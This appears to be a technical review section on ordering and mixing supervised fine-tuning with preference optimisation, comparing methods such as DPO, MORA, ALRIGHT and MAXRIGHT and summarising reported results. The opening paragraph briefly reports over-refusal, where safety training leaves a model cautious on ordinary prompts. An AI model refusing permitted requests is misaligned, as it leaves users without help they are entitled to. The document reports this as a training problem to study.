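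AdvBench and AlpacaEval hardly conflict. A model could do very well on both by refusing every AdvBench prompt and answering every AlpacaEval prompt. When safety training lowers the win rate on everyday instructions, the model has probably become cautious on prompts that don't call for it, as in the studies of over-refusal. Merged prompts may work for the same reason as well-matched harmless examples, by teaching the model where caution is needed.

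On this reading, Huang and colleagues are right that part of the apparent conflict comes from the data. Richer prompts can't remove the rest. When a user asks how to fill a closed room with chlorine, for example, helpfulness and safety still conflict, because training on a different question doesn't make that one safe to answer.

### How these methods compare with SFT

Huang and colleagues report the clearest SFT scores. In addition to the Llama 3 results in the table, their Mistral SFT model scored 20.2 per cent for harmlessness and 43.0 on TruthfulQA, with a win rate of 26.8 per cent. When they trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness one after another, ordinary DPO raised the Mistral model's win rate to 72.9 per cent but its harmlessness to only 27.1 per cent. MORA raised the win rate to 82.0 per cent and harmlessness to 99.2 per cent. Ordinary DPO therefore improved on SFT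 but did not come close to balancing the goals.

Tsoi and Dönmez also report SFT scores, which MODPO beat on some pairs of goals but not others. The RACO paper plots each model before preference training, which for the base models means after SFT. Most baselines in the other studies are preference methods. Lee and colleagues and Tan and colleagues include Rewards-in-Context, but neither group lists plain SFT among the methods it compares.

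Even where SFT scores exist, they are for the model that preference training started from, not for a separate SFT model trained on matched data. MORA's chosen responses would be particularly good data for testing SFT, because each one already does well on both goals.

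## How should demonstrations and preference pairs be combined?

Developers usually run SFT first and preference optimisation second, and most of the evidence supports that order. With a large enough budget, a small share of demonstrations followed by a larger share of preference pairs tends to work best. The second stage can undo some of what the model learned in the first, but alternating between the two losses throughout training seems to limit this.

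### Why SFT usually comes first

SFT on demonstrations can first make a rare response common enough for preference training to build on. In the bleach example, preference training made the careful answer the most likely response when it started at 10 per cent, but left it rare when it started at 0.1 per cent.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, saw a similar effect when they ran DPO directly on pretrained models. Small models improved little or not at all. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at school mathematics.

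The mathematics data required step-by-step working in a set format, but the pretrained model often gave only a short answer. The researchers read 50 test responses and found that DPO on 10,000 pairs had led the model to show some working but had not taught it the format. Using a tenth of the examples for SFT instead of DPO solved most of the problem. The researchers report that even a small SFT share improved the mathematics results by 15 to 20 per cent.

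The SFT stage can be fairly short. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran DPO from several points along an SFT run. The results after DPO levelled off once SFT had run for about 150 steps, or roughly 19,000 conversations.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples between the two stages. They trained more than 1,000 Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and school mathematics. The totals ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent went to SFT.

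With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. As the total number of examples grew, the best share of preference pairs also grew, often to three pairs for each demonstration. On three of the four tasks (all but instruction-following), 5,000 examples with a 25 per cent SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75 per cent share. In mathematics, the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

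These comparisons assume that a demonstration costs the same as a preference label. When the researchers used GPT-4o to produce the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023, about twice the $0.0011 cost of a preference label. The relative difference is much smaller for human work, for which they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per label.

They then simulated cost ratios from ten to one down to one to five. Spending mainly on SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a preference label. An expert's careful answer to a question about chemicals is unlikely to cost less than a choice between two existing answers, so the usual advice would be to buy a few expert answers and then collect comparisons.

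The study trained and tested each skill separately, so it did not measure a trade-off between goals. A developer balancing two goals might need more demonstrations than the study suggests, because the first stage has to make balanced responses reasonably common across many kinds of prompt.

### What a later stage erases

Training with either loss can undo what the model learned from the other. The SFT loss doesn't include rejected responses, so SFT after DPO can make them likely again. DPO's $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference model only on the preference data, so if the demonstrations covered other prompts, DPO can change the model's answers to those prompts without affecting the DPO loss.

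SFT seems to overwrite more than DPO does. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They made 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each again on different mixtures of the two groups' answers.

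A second round of SFT made every version neutral when the new data were roughly balanced. DPO on balanced data left the models close to their starting positions, and it made a strongly partisan model neutral only when the data clearly favoured the other side. This fits the theory, since the DPO loss on evenly split labels is lowest when the model keeps the reference model's odds, while SFT trains the model to match the split.

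A late SFT stage is therefore a good way to replace an unwanted balance, but using it to add a new skill risks upsetting a balance that is already good.

Liu and colleagues also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Models trained with GRPO last exaggerated the majority opinion in their data less than models trained with DPO last. However, some models with a strong initial preference could not return to neutral in any training sequence that included GRPO.

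### Switching between the losses

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that forgetting can be permanent when one stage follows the other. They judge a model by a weighted sum of its two losses:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

For some datasets, DPO followed by SFT always ends a fixed distance above the lowest possible weighted sum of the two losses, however long each stage lasts and for every weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The proof uses a simplified model in which only the final layer learns, and other datasets may cause much less forgetting.

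Minimising the weighted sum of the two losses directly means calculating both at every step, which increased the running time on Llama-3-8B by up to 58 per cent. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use less compute by updating the model on one loss at a time.

The first, ALRIGHT, takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.25$, about one step in four uses DPO. The average update is the same as for the weighted sum.

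The second, MAXRIGHT, measures how far each loss is above its best achievable value, multiplies the distances by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and trains on the loss with the larger result. Suppose the weights are equal, the DPO loss is 0.5 with a best value of 0.3, and the SFT loss is 1.6 with a best value of 1.5. The next step uses DPO, because its distance is 0.2 and SFT's is 0.1. Developers have to estimate the best values beforehand by training on each loss separately.

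For the simplified model, the paper proves that ALRIGHT's expected distance from the best weighted sum approaches zero as training gets longer, given a suitable learning rate. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly halves the bound on that distance. The paper proves no such result for MAXRIGHT.

For the main test, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on GPT-4's answers to general instructions and on human preference pairs. The sequential models went through SFT and then DPO, with four passes through the data split between the two stages in proportion to the weights. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the preference dataset. The last column shows the average score over the three weights on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

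| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 72.9% |
| Weighted sum | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 73.3% |

The three joint methods had much higher win rates than sequential training. The differences on MMLU were small, and at some weights ALRIGHT or MAXRIGHT scored slightly below the sequential model.

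The sequential model did surprisingly badly against responses from the preference dataset, given that it had just finished training on that dataset. In one published example, when asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model began, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The other models gave fuller answers, more like GPT-4's demonstrations. The win rate may therefore mainly measure how much of the SFT style each model kept, and a GPT-4 judge could well favour that style.

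The comparison may also exaggerate the forgetting. The joint methods stopped training once they reached a target, but the sequential models had no such rule. The DPO stage also used the same learning rate as SFT, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is a hundred times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ that Wang and colleagues give as the usual rate for DPO. Fernando and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the model, which normally allows a higher rate. Even so, a lower rate in the DPO stage might have preserved more of the demonstrations' style.

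### Why four rounds of interleaving failed

Wang and colleagues alternated more coarsely, dividing their SFT data and preference data into four parts each and training on them in turn. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Each return to SFT brought the score back to about 5 per cent. DPO reached a higher score in each of the first three rounds but made no difference in the fourth, which is hard to explain. The best result was below the 15.6 and 17.3 per cent that the two main models reached with one SFT stage followed by one DPO stage. The researchers conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting.

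This doesn't contradict the results for ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, because the switching was far less frequent. ALRIGHT can change losses at any step and MAXRIGHT compared them every ten steps, whereas one pass through a quarter of UltraChat, the 200,000 conversations Wang and colleagues normally used for SFT, takes about 390 steps. When Fernando and colleagues compared the losses only every 1,000 steps, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with MAXRIGHT also swung back and forth between the two goals.

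Learning rates probably contributed too. The usual learning rate for SFT is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 40 times the usual rate for DPO. If the interleaving experiment used these rates, each SFT stage could easily have reversed the DPO stage before it. Fernando and colleagues used the same rate for both.

The data and the tests also differed. What the models learned from preference pairs raised their AlpacaEval 2 scores, so training on the demonstrations again lowered those scores. In Fernando and colleagues' test, forgetting the demonstrations lowered the score, seemingly because the judge favoured what the models had learned from them. Both experiments are consistent with a model's outputs shifting towards whichever data it was trained on last.

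Wang and colleagues also tried minimising the two losses together, adjusting the weight on DPO automatically, but got poor results with every setting. In *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), combining SFT and reinforcement learning with a fixed weight did worse on school mathematics than reinforcement learning alone. But the weighted sum worked well for Fernando and colleagues, and Cohere used an equal-weight combination for Command A's safety model. Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training may work better when the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour.

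### A better SFT model may be a worse starting point

Wang and colleagues also found that lowering the SFT learning rate can make the DPO that follows more effective. Cutting the rate to a twentieth of its usual value raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's AlpacaEval score only from 5.7 to 6.7 per cent before DPO, but from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent after the same DPO stage. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a lower rate raised the score after DPO from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent.

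They then replaced the SFT loss with a version that discourages large departures from the original model. With this change, the Mistral model scored lower after SFT (6.2 per cent instead of 6.7) but higher after DPO (23.1 per cent instead of 21.5). Developers who plan to use both stages should therefore choose an SFT model by its results after preference training.

Too much SFT can do lasting damage. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning restored general abilities that SFT had weakened, but not when SFT had continued for too long.

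### When the pairs repeat the demonstrations

A preference stage adds little if its pairs contain mostly the same information as the demonstrations. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* shows this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The main task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using about 283,000 labelled examples. Each DPO pair used the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

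| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The range is 0.6 points, with one run for each method. The best model also trained for longer than the SFT-only model.

With just two possible answers, the losses are almost the same. The two probabilities add up to one, so

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

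The left-hand side is the SFT loss, and the right-hand side is this study's version of DPO without a reference model, at $\beta = 1$. The experiments mostly used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes how strongly each example affects training but adds no information. The equality also explains why DPO did well here without an SFT stage. Naming the wrong label gives the model no new information, whereas a rejected answer about bleach can show a particular way to fail.

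The study also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. DPO improved a measure of textual overlap by at most 0.28 points, about the same as the random variation between samples. Using five rejected attempts per sonnet brought no improvement. The 65 to 97 different prompts may have been too few for the comparisons to help, which fits the finding that SFT works best on small budgets.

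### What developers did in 2026

Two technical reports from 2026 show how developers have adapted the usual order. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models from Mistral. For the general chat models, SFT trains each model to match the word probabilities of a larger Mistral model. Each model then goes through an online version of DPO, in which it writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model compares them, so the pairs are always on-policy.

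The reward model estimates the probability that one response is better than the other, rather than just picking a winner. If it gives the first response a 70 per cent chance of being better, the loss counts the comparison 70 per cent in favour of the first and 30 per cent in favour of the second. Training then stops widening the gap between the two once the trained model's implied preference is also 70 per cent, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening it. Any response that repeats itself endlessly automatically loses the comparison. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or DPO on fixed pairs.

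The reasoning models go through SFT, then GRPO, then online DPO to improve their conversation. Part of the GRPO stage scores each response against a list of criteria, such as faithfulness to the prompt and overall quality, and the reward is the share of criteria met. This gives every criterion equal weight, so a response can make up for failing one by passing another.

In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used a more complicated sequence to train a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model. They first trained it to imitate 5.5 million solutions from a larger model, then ran a short DPO stage on about 18,000 pairs. They followed this with two rounds of reinforcement learning, two short SFT stages on topics where the model was still weak, and then a third round of reinforcement learning.

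Returning to SFT after reinforcement learning is risky. *SRFT* (2025) found that this order consistently gave worse results on reasoning tasks than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Prignano and colleagues warn that SFT can pull a model away from the problem-solving approach it learned from its own attempts. To limit this, they included some of the model's own solutions in the SFT data and, after each SFT stage, averaged the model's parameters with those from before the stage. They found that the averaging kept much of the new knowledge without losing what the model had learned from reinforcement learning.
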